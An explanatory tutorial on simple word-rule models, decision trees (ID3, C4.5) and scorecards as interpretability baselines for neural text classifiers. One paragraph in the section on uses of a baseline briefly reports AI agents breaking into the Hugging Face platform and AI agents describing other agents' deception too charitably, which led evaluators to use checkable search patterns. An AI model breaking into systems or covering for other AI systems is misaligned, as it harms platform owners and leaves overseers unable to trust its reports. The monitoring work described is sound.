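# Simple rule-based models as interpretability baselines for text classifiers

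## What a readable baseline is and why it is used

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as *spam* or *not spam*. Schools use text classifiers to flag essays that a machine may have written, and websites use them to moderate posts. The most accurate ones are neural networks, whose workings are hard to follow. A much older kind consists of a few questions or rules about which words occur in the text, which a person can read directly. Researchers use these word rules as a baseline, a simple model they compare with a more complicated one to judge it.

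### Word features

One text classification task is deciding whether a short film review is positive or negative. For an early version of this task, described in *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan collected reviews from an internet newsgroup, took the correct label from each reviewer's rating, and deleted the rating from the text. Accuracy is the share of texts that a model labels correctly. Their experiments used 700 positive and 700 negative reviews, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

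A word feature is a yes-or-no input that says whether a given word occurs in the text. The vocabulary is the set of word features a model may use. With a vocabulary of *waste*, *superb* and *boring*, the model receives the review "A superb cast, but a waste of two hours" only as yes, yes, no. Pang and colleagues used a vocabulary of 16,165 items, the words and punctuation marks that appeared at least four times in their reviews. Their best learning method, which gives every feature a weight, reached 82.9% accuracy with yes-or-no features and 72.8% with counts of how often each word occurred.

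Word features discard word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same three words, so a model that uses only these features must give them the same label. Pang and colleagues tried marking every word that follows a negation, which made almost no difference, and adding pairs of neighbouring words as features, which left accuracy at 82.7%. In the reviews, they found a pattern spanning whole paragraphs that they called "thwarted expectations", in which the reviewer lists everything that should have made the film brilliant and then says that it fails. Most of the words in such a review are praise. Some negative sentences, such as "How could anyone sit through this movie?", contain no obviously negative word.

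### One classifier in three forms

A decision tree is a model that asks one question at a time, each answer choosing the next question, until it reaches a label. The end points, where the tree gives a label, are its leaves. Here is a tree with three questions and four leaves:

```
Does "waste" occur?
  yes -> negative
  no  -> Does "superb" occur?
           yes -> positive
           no  -> Does "boring" occur?
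                    yes -> negative
                    no  -> positive
```

A rule set is a list of if-then conditions that together decide the label. The same classifier as a rule set:

- If *waste* occurs, the review is negative.
- If *boring* occurs and *superb* does not, the review is negative.
- Otherwise the review is positive.

A scorecard is a linear model that adds a fixed weight for each feature present and compares the sum with a threshold. For example, *waste* could have a weight of −3, *superb* +2 and *boring* −1, with a review labelled positive if the sum is 0 or more. The review with the superb cast scores −3 + 2 = −1, so the scorecard labels it negative, and the tree gives the same label at its first question. The tree, the rules and the scorecard agree on all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no features.

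Decision trees and scorecards are not always interchangeable. Suppose a tree labels a review negative when exactly one of the words *not* and *bad* occurs, and positive when both or neither occur. A scorecard adds the weights of the words that occur and labels the review positive if the sum is at least a threshold *t*. No scorecard over these two words can reproduce the tree's labels. A review with neither word has a sum of 0 and must be positive, so *t* is at most 0. A review with only one of the words must be negative, so each weight is below *t*. The two weights together are then below 2*t*, which is no higher than *t*, so the scorecard labels a review with both words negative, although the tree labels it positive.

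Trees and rule sets also differ in how easily a person can check or edit one part. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) calls a rule *stand-alone* if its own text fully specifies when it applies, so that a person can check or edit it without rereading the rest. The rule about *boring* and *superb* is stand-alone, but the tree's question about *boring* is not, because its effect depends on two earlier answers.

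Scorecards can be very small, and people can write them without any training data. Pang and colleagues asked two graduate students in computer science to list words they thought would reveal a reviewer's opinion, then labelled each review by whether it contained more positive or negative words from the list. The first student's ten words reached 58% accuracy and the second student's seventeen reached 64%. The first list tied on 75% of reviews, largely because many contained none of its words. Pang and colleagues then took a quick look at word frequencies and made their own list of fourteen items, which reached 69% with ties on only 16%. Their list had an unfair advantage because they had also looked at the test reviews. But the gain came from choosing better words rather than more of them, since the list was shorter than the second student's and included *still* and the question mark, which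 few people would think of unprompted.

### Neural text classifiers

Developers usually build a neural text classifier from a language model already trained on a very large amount of text. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a label, then continue the training on labelled texts, which is called fine-tuning. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-written text by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, on about 610,000 labelled documents.

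Anyone with a copy of such a network can look at its weights, just as with a scorecard, but none of the weights corresponds to a particular word. The network turns each text into long lists of numbers and mixes them together layer after layer, so a single weight deep in the network helps process nearly every text, whatever its words. The network's individual units, called neurons, are not much easier to interpret. Dugan and colleagues note that one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input.

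### What counts as readable

People call a model readable when they can follow one of its decisions, understand each of its parts, or work through the whole of it. A model can have one of these properties without the others. The usual terms for them come from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which distinguished three senses of transparency.

A model is *simulatable* if the entire model is small and simple enough for a person to work through by hand in reasonable time. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) gives the example of START, a decision tree for sorting casualties in an emergency, which ambulance crews memorise and apply in seconds. Lipton pointed out that simulatability may have two senses for trees, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the length of the path to one decision, because the path can be short even when the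 model is huge. In a full tree where every path has 20 questions, a person can check any single decision by answering 20 questions, but the whole tree contains 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 questions.

*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Word features do well here, since everyone knows what it means for *boring* to occur in a text. But a reader can understand a part of a model without knowing why it is there. Monson (1997), in *Classifying Text with ID3 and C4.5*, printed a small tree that picks out texts about service providers. Its second test is whether the word *with* occurs. If it does, the tree labels the text "something else", and the printed counts show 50 sample texts reaching that leaf with no errors. A reader can follow this step and still not see what *with* has to do with service providers. Scorecard weights need similar caution.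 In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age and infancy.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably arrives at a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks. A transparent training procedure doesn't guarantee a readable model. ID3, Ross Quinlan's algorithm for growing decision trees, can be described in a few lines, yet it can grow a tree that nobody could read.

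*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, still uses all three distinctions and limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. A limit is necessary because, as Lipton observed, a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. In a revised version of the essay, Lipton (2018) concluded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should first define the term. For a baseline, simulatability is the most demanding and most useful of the three, since a person who can work through the whole model can tell what it will do on new texts.

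### Accuracy and fidelity

A rule set can also serve as a simplified description of a neural classifier, and then accuracy is the wrong measure of success. Fidelity is the share of texts on which an explanation or simplified model gives the same label as the model it explains. Suppose a neural classifier labels 100 reviews and gets only 60 right, and a rule set meant to describe it gives the following results:

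| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules give the same label | 57 | 38 |
| Rules give the other label | 3 | 2 |

The rules match the classifier on 57 + 38 = 95 reviews, so their fidelity is 95%. With only two labels, the rules are right when they agree with a correct classifier or disagree with a wrong one, which happens on 57 + 2 = 59 reviews. They describe the classifier well and are about as inaccurate as it is. A different rule set that labels 90 of the 100 reviews correctly would be far more accurate, but its fidelity could not exceed 70%, because it would get at least 30 reviews right that the classifier gets wrong.

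Even perfect fidelity does not show how the classifier works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example in which a system copies its yes-or-no input to two places, A and B, and outputs yes if either holds yes. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Researchers can tell that both are incomplete only by changing A or B separately inside the system.

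### Three uses of a baseline

The most direct use of a readable baseline is to replace the neural model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that attempts to explain opaque models are likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should design models for high-stakes decisions to be interpretable from the start. The rules are then the model itself, so their fidelity to another model is not a concern. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes a recent case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, needed to classify messages while investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text-search patterns. The AI agents could have classified the messages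 themselves, but METR had seen them describe other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably. Any such bias in a search pattern would have to be written into the pattern, where anyone could check for it.

Replacing a neural model with a readable one may reduce accuracy, and Lipton cautioned against giving up predictive power without a good reason. A readable baseline shows how much would be lost when both models are trained on the same texts and compared on new ones. Dugan and colleagues made this comparison with a linear model over more than 930 linguistic features, such as punctuation marks, function words and parts of speech. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of the texts it should catch that it does catch. On texts from the same collection as the training data, the linguistic model scored 77.9 and the fine-tuned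 Gemma model 98.0. On a separate test set meant to differ from the training data, the scores were 72.0 and 75.2. For academic peer reviews, with GPT-4o as the machine author, they were 99.6 and 100. The gap therefore ranged from 0.4 to 20.1 points, depending on the texts. With so many features, the linguistic model is decomposable at best, meaning that its individual parts can be understood. A model small enough to simulate could score lower.

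The remaining use is to test interpretability methods, which are meant to show what a neural network has learned. One common method is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A probe may be able to predict whether a review is positive even if the network has not learned to work out the reviewer's opinion. *Dead Salmons* reports a test of this using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and BERT, a widely studied language model. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than random guessing. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, gave such similar results that no layer of the trained network was statistically distinguishable from them, although the later layers came closer. A plausible reason is that the words themselves carry much of the answer, and random layers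 preserve some information about them. A trained network can pass this test, since BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies when the task was to identify parts of speech.

A word-rule baseline measures how well the label can be predicted from the words alone. If a method finds something in the network that predicts the label no better than five well-chosen words, there is little evidence that it has found anything beyond those words. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activations into parts that people can name. In one of those studies, the tool's apparent advantage in classification shrank once the researchers added a stronger baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that the network itself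 may not use a feature that predicts the label well, so beating the baseline is only part of the evidence a method needs.

### The choices involved

The builder of a readable baseline first picks a vocabulary and a method for choosing which words to test. A larger vocabulary allows a larger model, so the builder must also decide when to stop the model growing, which requires some test of whether people can read the result. The builder then compares the baseline with a neural classifier. If the baseline falls too far short, a language model can help write better rules. Another decision is whether to fit the rules to the correct labels, which favours accuracy, or to the neural classifier's labels, which favours fidelity. Anyone who then tests an interpretability method against the baseline has to limit the number of features, rules or nodes that an explanation may use, and apply the same limit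 to both. Otherwise a method with thousands of features can beat a ten-question tree just because it is larger.

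## Building a decision tree over words with ID3

ID3 grows a decision tree from labelled examples by choosing the question with the highest information gain at each node. Quinlan developed it in the late 1970s for a chess problem set by the AI researcher Donald Michie. The task was to decide, from simple features of the board, whether the side with a king and knight would lose to a king and rook within a fixed number of moves. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) gives the standard account of the algorithm. ID3 looks only one question ahead, whereas its 1960s ancestor, the Concept Learning System, looked several ahead, which could take a lot of computation.

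The chess features, like word features, are yes-or-no. In one experiment, 49 features gave 715 distinct descriptions of positions, and a tree with about 150 nodes (questions and leaves) labelled all 715 correctly. Trees grown from a random fifth of the descriptions labelled over 84% of the rest correctly.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty about the label in bits. If a share *p* of the texts in a set S is negative and the rest are positive, the entropy of S is

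```
H(S) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
```

where 0 × log₂(0) counts as 0. A set that is half negative and half positive has an entropy of 1 bit, and a set with only one label has an entropy of 0. If one text in five is negative, the entropy is 0.72 bits.

Asking whether a word *w* occurs divides S into the texts that contain the word, S_yes, and those that don't, S_no. Information gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it, with each group weighted by its size:

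```
Gain(S, w) = H(S) − (|S_yes| / |S|) × H(S_yes) − (|S_no| / |S|) × H(S_no)
```

Here |S| is the number of texts in S.

### The algorithm

For word features, ID3 works as follows:

1. Start with all the training texts.
2. If they all have the same label, make a leaf with that label and stop.
3. If no word in the vocabulary divides them, make a leaf with their most common label and stop.
4. Otherwise, calculate the gain of every word, ask about the word with the highest gain, and divide the texts by the answer.
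5. Repeat from step 2 for each of the two groups separately.

Step 3 applies when the remaining texts contain the same vocabulary words but have different labels, so no tree over those words could separate them. For large training sets, Quinlan's original program first grew a tree from a random sample, tested it on the remaining examples, added some of the mistakes to the sample and started again. Either way, the computation is modest and grows in proportion to the number of texts, the number of words and the number of questions in the tree.

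### A worked example with eight reviews

Suppose the training texts are eight two-word reviews:

- Negative: "bad plot", "bad acting", "bad slow", "not great"
- Positive: "great cast", "great fun", "great score", "moving story"

Four are negative and four positive, so the starting entropy is 1 bit. The vocabulary has eleven words. The word *bad* occurs in three reviews, all negative, which have an entropy of 0. The other five reviews are one negative and four positive, with an entropy of 0.72. The gain of *bad* is therefore 1 − 3/8 × 0 − 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.55 bits. The same calculation for *great* and *not* gives much less:

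| Word | Reviews with the word | Reviews without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bad* | 3 negative, 0 positive | 1 negative, 4 positive | 0.55 |
| *great* | 1 negative, 3 positive | 3 negative, 1 positive | 0.19 |
| *not* | 1 negative, 0 positive | 3 negative, 4 positive | 0.14 |

The other eight words each occur in a single review, so they have the same gain as *not*. ID3 splits on *bad* first. The three reviews that contain it are all negative and form a leaf.

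ID3 then recalculates the gains for the remaining five reviews, "not great" and the four positive ones. Now *not* separates the labels perfectly, so its gain is the whole remaining entropy, 0.72 bits. The gain of *great* is only 0.07. Both groups now have a single label, and the tree is finished:

```
if "bad" occurs:
    negative
else:
    if "not" occurs:
        negative
    else:
        positive
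```

The tree labels all eight reviews correctly by testing for two words, *bad* and *not*. It doesn't test for *great*, which had the second-highest gain at the start, because a word's gain depends on which texts remain after earlier splits. But the tree labels any text with neither *bad* nor *not* as positive, including "dull plot", and it labels "not bad" as negative.

### What C4.5 added

C4.5 is Quinlan's 1993 successor to ID3. One of its changes was to the way it ranks questions. Plain information gain favours questions with many possible answers. Monson gave the example of a patient's Social Security number, which is different for everyone and so separates the training cases perfectly, but is useless for predicting whether a new patient needs surgery. C4.5 divides the gain of a question by its split information, which is the entropy of the answer itself:

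```
Gain ratio = Gain / Split information
```

The gain ratio matters even for word features, which have only two answers, because the answer for a rare word is nearly always no and so has little entropy. In the eight reviews, *not* has a split information of 0.54 bits and a gain ratio of 0.25, ahead of *great* at 0.19. To keep questions from being chosen only because they have little split information, C4.5 considers only those whose gain is at least average. The average gain over the eleven words is 0.18 bits, so *not* is excluded and *bad* still comes first. On a chess task with only yes-or-no features, Quinlan found that the gain ratio produced a tree of 143 nodes, compared with 175 for the smallest tree previously known.

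C4.5 can also use numbers, such as how often a word occurs. It sorts the values found in the training texts and tries a threshold halfway between each neighbouring pair. If *bad* occurs 0, 1, 2 or 4 times, the candidate thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. More thresholds mean more chances to find one that fits the training texts by luck. Quinlan (1996), in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, corrected for this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the number of thresholds. Across twenty datasets, the correction made the trees 12% smaller and reduced errors by 4% on average. One tree for diagnosing diabetes shrank from 128 nodes to 44.

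The remaining addition was pruning, which replaces part of a finished tree with a single leaf. C4.5 does this without extra data, by estimating pessimistically how many errors each leaf would make on new texts. For a leaf with *n* training texts and no errors, it finds the error rate *e* at which the leaf would still have a chosen probability, such as 25%, of making no errors on *n* texts, by solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.25. An error-free leaf with 50 texts gets an error rate of 2.7%, but one with 2 texts gets 50%. C4.5 then adds up the expected errors of the leaves below a question and replaces the question with a single leaf if that leaf would have fewer. In the eight-review tree, the two leaves below *not* have a total of 1.9 expected errors and a single leaf would have 2.3, so C4.5 keeps the question.

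### Choosing the word features

The person building the tree decides what counts as a word before ID3 runs. *Bad*, *bad* and *BAD* are different strings, and without lower-casing a tree may need a separate question for each. Merging them shortens the tree and gives ID3 more examples of each word, which usually helps accuracy when there are few texts. But lower-casing can remove useful distinctions. *On the Role of Text Preprocessing in Neural Network Architectures* (2017) points out that it makes the company name *Apple* identical to the word for the fruit.

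Stemming goes further and cuts words down to a common stem. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Turning Tweets Into Knowledge*, a lecture on classifying tweets about Apple, *argue*, *argued*, *argues* and *arguing* all become *argu*, so one question can replace four. But stemming also makes some questions harder to understand. In a real tweet from the lecture, "customer care service" becomes "custom care servic", so a tree that tests for *custom* may be detecting complaints about customer service.

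People building text classifiers often delete very common words, known as stop words, on the grounds that they do little to predict the label. Lists of stop words often include *not*. Deleting it from the eight reviews turns "not great" into "great", and ID3 then needs five tests instead of two, including tests for *cast*, *fun* and *score* to separate this review from the positive ones that contain *great*.

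Yes-or-no features usually give a more readable tree than counts, since "does *bad* occur?" is easier to check than "does *bad* occur more than twice?" Counts could improve accuracy if repetition matters, but they did worse than yes-or-no features in a linear model on Pang and colleagues' film reviews. Adding word pairs lets the tree detect "not bad" with one question, which can shorten the tree and correct mistakes about negation. But pairs make the vocabulary much larger, and most are rarer than either of their words, so a question about a pair tends to help classify fewer texts.

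A minimum document frequency removes words that occur in too few texts. In an MIT OpenCourseWare example, 1,181 tweets contained 3,289 different words after cleaning, of which only 56 occurred at least 20 times. Keeping the words found in at least 0.5% of the tweets, or about six tweets, left 309. This cutoff prevents the tree from using a word that happened to appear in two or three negative tweets, so it tends to make the tree shorter and more reliable on new texts. It can also remove rare words that are informative. With a minimum of two reviews in the worked example, only *bad* and *great* survive, and no tree can label more than seven of the eight reviews correctly. ID3 would still split on *great* after *bad*, because the split has a small gain, but both of its leaves would be positive, so the split would never change a label.

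### Limiting and pruning the tree

A depth limit caps the number of questions on any path. A limit of *d* allows at most 2ᵈ leaves, which bounds the time needed to read the tree. If the limit is too low, accuracy suffers because the tree stops while its groups still contain a mix of classes. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) judges a depth limit by the amount of training data. A full tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves, so 300 training examples leave about nine per leaf. The paper also suggests a minimum of five or more examples per leaf, so that a leaf is less likely to reflect chance.

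A minimum leaf size has a similar effect to a minimum document frequency, but it applies at every split. A word may be common in the whole collection but occur in only two of the texts that reach a particular point in the tree. With a minimum of five, ID3 cannot split on that word there. Small groups of texts then stay unsplit and get their most common label. This shortens the tree and usually lowers accuracy on the training texts, though it may raise accuracy on new ones.

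Another way to stop early is to require evidence that a word is related to the label. Even a random feature nearly always has some gain, because the proportions of the labels are rarely exactly the same on both sides of a split. In his 1986 account of ID3, Quinlan recommends using a chi-square test, a standard test of whether two things are unrelated, and allowing a question only if the test rules out chance with very high confidence, such as 99%. This worked well with a few dozen chess features, but it is a weaker safeguard with a large vocabulary. About 1% of irrelevant words will pass by chance, or about 33 words out of 3,289.

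With pruning on held-out data, the builder doesn't have to guess which questions will be useful. The builder sets aside some labelled texts, grows a full tree from the rest, then works upwards from the leaves, replacing a question with a leaf whenever this causes no extra errors on the held-out texts. Suppose the held-out reviews are "not dull" (positive), "not boring" (positive) and "bad script" (negative). The worked example's question about *not* mislabels two of them, and a positive leaf in its place mislabels none. Pruning therefore removes the question, although C4.5 had kept it based on its estimate from the training texts. The remaining tree has one question and labels seven of the original eight reviews correctly.

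The disadvantage is that the held-out texts cannot be used to grow the tree, which matters when labels are scarce. Mingers (1989), in *An Empirical Comparison of Pruning Methods for Decision Tree Induction*, compared five pruning methods and found that this one, reduced-error pruning, was among the three that performed well. Pruning was meant to make trees easier to understand as well as more accurate. Quinlan (1986), in *Simplifying Decision Trees*, observed that accurate trees were often too complex for experts to understand, and questioned whether such trees counted as knowledge.

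### Two published trees

MIT OpenCourseWare used the 309 words from the Apple tweets to grow a tree with CART, an algorithm similar to ID3 that usually ranks questions by a different measure of how mixed the labels are. The tree decides whether a tweet is negative:

```
if "freak" occurs: negative
else if "hate" occurs: negative
else if "wtf" occurs: negative
else: not negative
```

The tree labels a tweet negative if it contains *freak*, *hate* or *wtf*, and not negative otherwise. The order of the questions doesn't affect the labels, so a reader can treat the tree as a list of three words. Such a short list misses most negative tweets. On 355 new tweets, it caught 18 of the 55 negative ones and wrongly flagged 6 others.

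Here is the whole of Monson's service-provider tree, grown from 92 messages on a mailing list about Winsock 2, a Windows networking interface. The numbers show how many of the messages reached each leaf and how many of those it mislabelled:

```
if "ssl" occurs: service provider (5, 0 wrong)
else if "with" occurs: something else (50, 0 wrong)
else if "ssl/winsock2" occurs: service provider (3, 0 wrong)
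else if "available" occurs: service provider (2, 0 wrong)
else: something else (32, 4 wrong)
```

The tree labels a message as being about service providers if it mentions *ssl*, an encryption protocol, or if it doesn't contain *with* but does contain *ssl/winsock2* or *available*. The order of the questions matters, because a message containing both *with* and *available* gets a different label from one containing only *available*. The tree includes the third question because Monson's program treated *ssl/winsock2* as a single word. If the program had split words at the slash, the first question would have identified those three messages too.

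Trees over words often contain questions as hard to justify as the one about *with*. *ACT* (2025) trained trees of depth 3 on two text datasets, one for spam detection and one for diagnosis, and found that the trees often tested generic words such as *our* and *any*. The trees were short enough to follow but did little to explain the decision.

### What a greedy search can miss

ID3 is greedy. It picks the question with the highest gain at each point and never revises that choice, so it can miss words that are only useful together. Suppose again that a review is negative when exactly one of the words *not* and *bad* occurs, and that all four combinations of the two words are equally common. Half the reviews with *not* are negative, and so are half of those without it, so *not* has a gain of 0, as does *bad*. Three questions about these two words would label every review correctly, but C4.5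 stops when every gain is 0, so with only these words it would make a single leaf and get half the reviews wrong. With a larger vocabulary, either algorithm would probably start with an unrelated word that had a small gain by chance.

The alternative to greedy search is to search for the best possible tree of a given size, which takes much more computation. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 109 real datasets and found that optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. With a fixed depth limit, greedy trees remained less accurate regardless of the amount of training data. Without a limit, they could match or exceed the optimal trees' accuracy as the data grew, but they were still larger. Greedy search is therefore a particular handicap for a baseline that people must be able to read, because a greedy tree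 usually needs extra questions to make up for a poor early choice.

Exact search for the optimal tree is rarely practical for text, because current methods struggle with hundreds or thousands of features. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite earlier comparisons in which greedy trees trailed optimal ones in accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 10 points on some datasets. They found that most of the loss comes from questions near the top of the tree. Their algorithm searches combinations of questions for the first few levels and assumes greedy choices below them. It was over 100 times faster than exact methods, with almost no loss of accuracy.

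## Why the tree becomes too large to read as the vocabulary grows

A better search can remove unnecessary questions from a tree, but some simple classifiers cannot be written as a small tree. Such classifiers become more likely as the vocabulary grows. The tree grows because some words change the meaning of others, most words are rare, many carry only a little evidence, and a few match the labels by coincidence. An ID3 tree can have no more leaves than there are training texts, since every leaf holds at least one text, but 10,000 training texts still allow a tree far too large for a person to read.

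### Words that change each other's meaning

Adding a ninth review, the positive "not bad", to the eight in the worked example introduces no new words. There are now four negative and five positive reviews, with an entropy of 0.99 bits. The word *bad* occurs in four reviews, three of them negative. Its gain falls from 0.55 to 0.23 bits but is still the highest. The word *not* occurs in one negative and one positive review, so its gain is only 0.003 bits, the lowest of the eleven words.

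ID3 therefore splits on *bad* again, but this time neither group has a single label. The reviews with *bad* are three negative ones and "not bad", and the word *not* separates them perfectly. The reviews without *bad* are four positive ones and "not great", and *not* separates those perfectly too. The finished tree asks about *not* on both branches:

```
if "bad" occurs:
    if "not" occurs: positive
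    else: negative
else:
    if "not" occurs: negative
    else: positive
```

The tree now has three questions instead of two. No smaller tree labels all nine reviews correctly, so a better search would not help. The tree is also harder to explain, because *not*, which was a sign of a negative review in the old tree, now has opposite effects depending on whether *bad* occurs.

The tree grows with the number of words that can be negated. Suppose a tree checks for ten opinion words one after another, and *not* reverses the meaning of each. Each of the ten branches then needs its own check for *not*, so ten checks become twenty. Checking for *not* first does not make the tree smaller, because the tree then needs two copies of the ten opinion-word checks, one for texts with *not* and one for texts without it.

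Researchers call this kind of repetition the replication problem. Pagallo (1989), in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, discussed it for rule sets in which any one of several combinations of features is enough for a label. Such rule sets do not always have a concise tree if each question tests a single original feature. For example, suppose a review is positive if it contains both *not* and *bad*, or both *must* and *see*, and is otherwise negative. The two rules fit on one line, but the tree needs six questions:

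```
if "not" occurs:
    if "bad" occurs: positive
    else:
        if "must" occurs:
            if "see" occurs: positive
            else: negative
        else: negative
else:
    if "must" occurs:
        if "see" occurs: positive
        else: negative
    else: negative
```

The first rule can fail because *not* is missing or because *bad* is missing. These failures are on different branches, so the tree has to test the second rule separately on each. A third rule of the same kind would bring the total to 14 questions.

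With ten such rules over twenty different words, any correct tree has at least 1,024 leaves. A text can contain exactly one word from each of the ten pairs in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and all such texts are negative. A leaf can be labeled negative only if the tests leading to it show that each pair is missing a word, since otherwise a text with a complete pair could reach the same leaf. Each of these texts lacks exactly one word per pair, so the tests on its path must check all ten missing words. Two texts with different missing words therefore cannot share a leaf.

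Pagallo's solution was to let the tree test for combinations of words. With one test for whether *not* and *bad* both occur and another for whether *must* and *see* both occur, the tree needs two tests instead of six. Choosing the combinations is difficult because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. Pagallo's algorithm adds combined features adaptively instead of listing them all in advance.

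Another solution is to give up the tree format. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines (1995) rewrote an ID3 tree as a default with exceptions. The tree covered 647 cases of a chess ending with a rook against a knight, and it tested the distance between the king and the rook in three separate places. In the rewritten version, the game is safe unless five conditions all hold, two of which can be met in either of two ways. The default covers 613 of the cases and the exceptions cover the other 34. This version fits in one long sentence, while Gaines thought the tree would be very tedious to put into words.

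### Rare words and synonyms

Most words occur in few texts, as in the Apple tweets. Even if a rare word reliably indicates the class, a question about it has low information gain, because the gain cannot exceed the entropy of the answer. For a word found in 1% of texts, the limit is 0.08 bits. The question separates the few texts that contain the word and leaves the rest together. ID3 then has to split on another rare word, and then another, so the tree becomes a long chain of questions to which the answer is usually no.

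Suppose each useful word occurs in 1% of the negative reviews that have not yet reached a leaf, and never in a positive review. After *k* questions, a fraction 0.99ᵏ of the negative reviews remains. The tree therefore needs 69 questions to identify half of the negative reviews and 230 to identify 90%. If each word occurs in 5% of the remaining negative reviews instead, it needs 14 and 45 questions.

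If every word in a chain leads to the same label, as in the tweet tree, the chain is just a list of words and is easier to read than most trees of the same size. But if some words lead to a positive label and others to a negative one, the order matters. A positive leaf at the fortieth question might mean that the review contains *charming* and none of the 39 words before it, so the reader has to keep the whole list in mind to understand that leaf.

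Synonyms make the chain longer. Suppose 12% of negative reviews complain that the film is boring, with 3% using each of the words *boring*, *dull*, *tedious* and *tiresome*. A single question about boredom would find them all, but a tree that tests one word at a time needs four. Stemming does not help, because the four words have different stems. A rule set can put all four in one condition, such as "if any of these words occurs".

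### Adding up weak evidence

Long chains would matter less if a few strong words held nearly all the useful information. Joachims (1998), in *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, tested this on Reuters news stories. The 9,603 training stories contained 9,962 different words, not counting stop words and words that occurred fewer than three times. Joachims ranked the words by their information gain for identifying stories in the "acq" category, then trained naive Bayes classifiers that each used only one band of the ranking. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent.

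Even the classifier that used only the words ranked 4,001 to 9,962 did much better than random guessing. Joachims conjectured that a good classifier should combine many words. The experiment does not quite prove this, because the low-ranked words might only duplicate information in the higher-ranked ones. Joachims thought it unlikely that they were all redundant.

Trees are very inefficient at combining many small pieces of evidence. The simplest example is a majority vote, which labels a text positive if it contains more than half of the words in a list of *n* words, where *n* is odd. A scorecard can do this by giving each word a weight of 1 and labeling the text positive if the total is at least (*n* + 1)/2.

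Now consider a tree that gives exactly the same labels. Suppose it has asked about fewer than (*n* + 1)/2 words on some path. Then at least (*n* + 1)/2 words remain. If all the remaining words occur, the text is positive, whatever the earlier answers were. If none of them occurs, the total is below (*n* + 1)/2 and the text is negative. Both texts follow the same path, so the tree cannot end it with a leaf yet. Every path therefore has at least (*n* + 1)/2 questions. Since each question has two answers, the tree has at least

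```
2^((n + 1)/2) leaves
```

For 21 words, this is 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves, compared with 21 weights and a threshold in the scorecard.

The actual number of leaves is much higher. With 21 words, a branch can end only after testing 11 words that occur or 11 that do not. Each leaf of the first kind corresponds to one of the 352,716 ways to choose 11 words out of 21. There are as many leaves of the second kind, so the smallest exact tree has 705,432 leaves. The order in which the tree tests the words doesn't change this total, because every word counts equally.

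A tree that only approximates the vote can be much smaller. Suppose each of the 21 words occurs independently in half of the texts. A tree that takes a majority vote of five of them has 20 leaves and agrees with the full vote on 67% of texts. A tree that uses eleven words has 924 leaves and agrees on 77%. Real words are much rarer and are not equally informative, so a small tree may agree with the full vote more or less often than this.

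For some problems, a smaller tree is almost as accurate. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, grew a tree of 17 nodes to decide whether a chess pawn could advance safely to the last rank without help from its king. Removing two features that dealt with special cases at the edge of the board cut the tree to 13 nodes, and it was still right on 99.998% of positions. Those features affected the answer in very few positions, whereas each word in a majority vote can change the result for many texts.

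### Splits that arise by chance

A large vocabulary also contains words that fit the training labels by chance. Suppose four positive and four negative texts reach a point in the tree, and the vocabulary includes 10,000 irrelevant words, each of which occurs independently in 5% of texts. The probability that a given word occurs in two particular texts and none of the other six is 0.05² × 0.95⁶, or about 0.0018. There are six pairs of positive texts and six pairs of negative texts, so the probability that a word occurs in exactly two texts, both with the same label, is 12 times as high, or about 0.022. That amounts to about 220 of the 10,000 words.

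Each of these words has an information gain of 0.31 bits, compared with 0.19 for *great* in the original eight reviews. ID3 would therefore choose any of the 220 irrelevant words over a useful word like *great*. About eight more irrelevant words will occur in exactly three texts, all with the same label, which gives them a gain of 0.55 bits, the same as *bad* in the original example.

These coincidences are mainly a problem low in the tree, where few texts remain. Among 400 positive and 400 negative texts, an irrelevant word that occurs in 5% of texts will be in about 40, and all 40 are extremely unlikely to have the same label. As the tree divides the texts into smaller groups, an irrelevant word is more likely to match the labels by chance. A question chosen because of such a match makes the tree longer without showing how the label depends on the text. It can also separate texts that belong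 together, so that ID3 has to repeat the same useful question on both branches.

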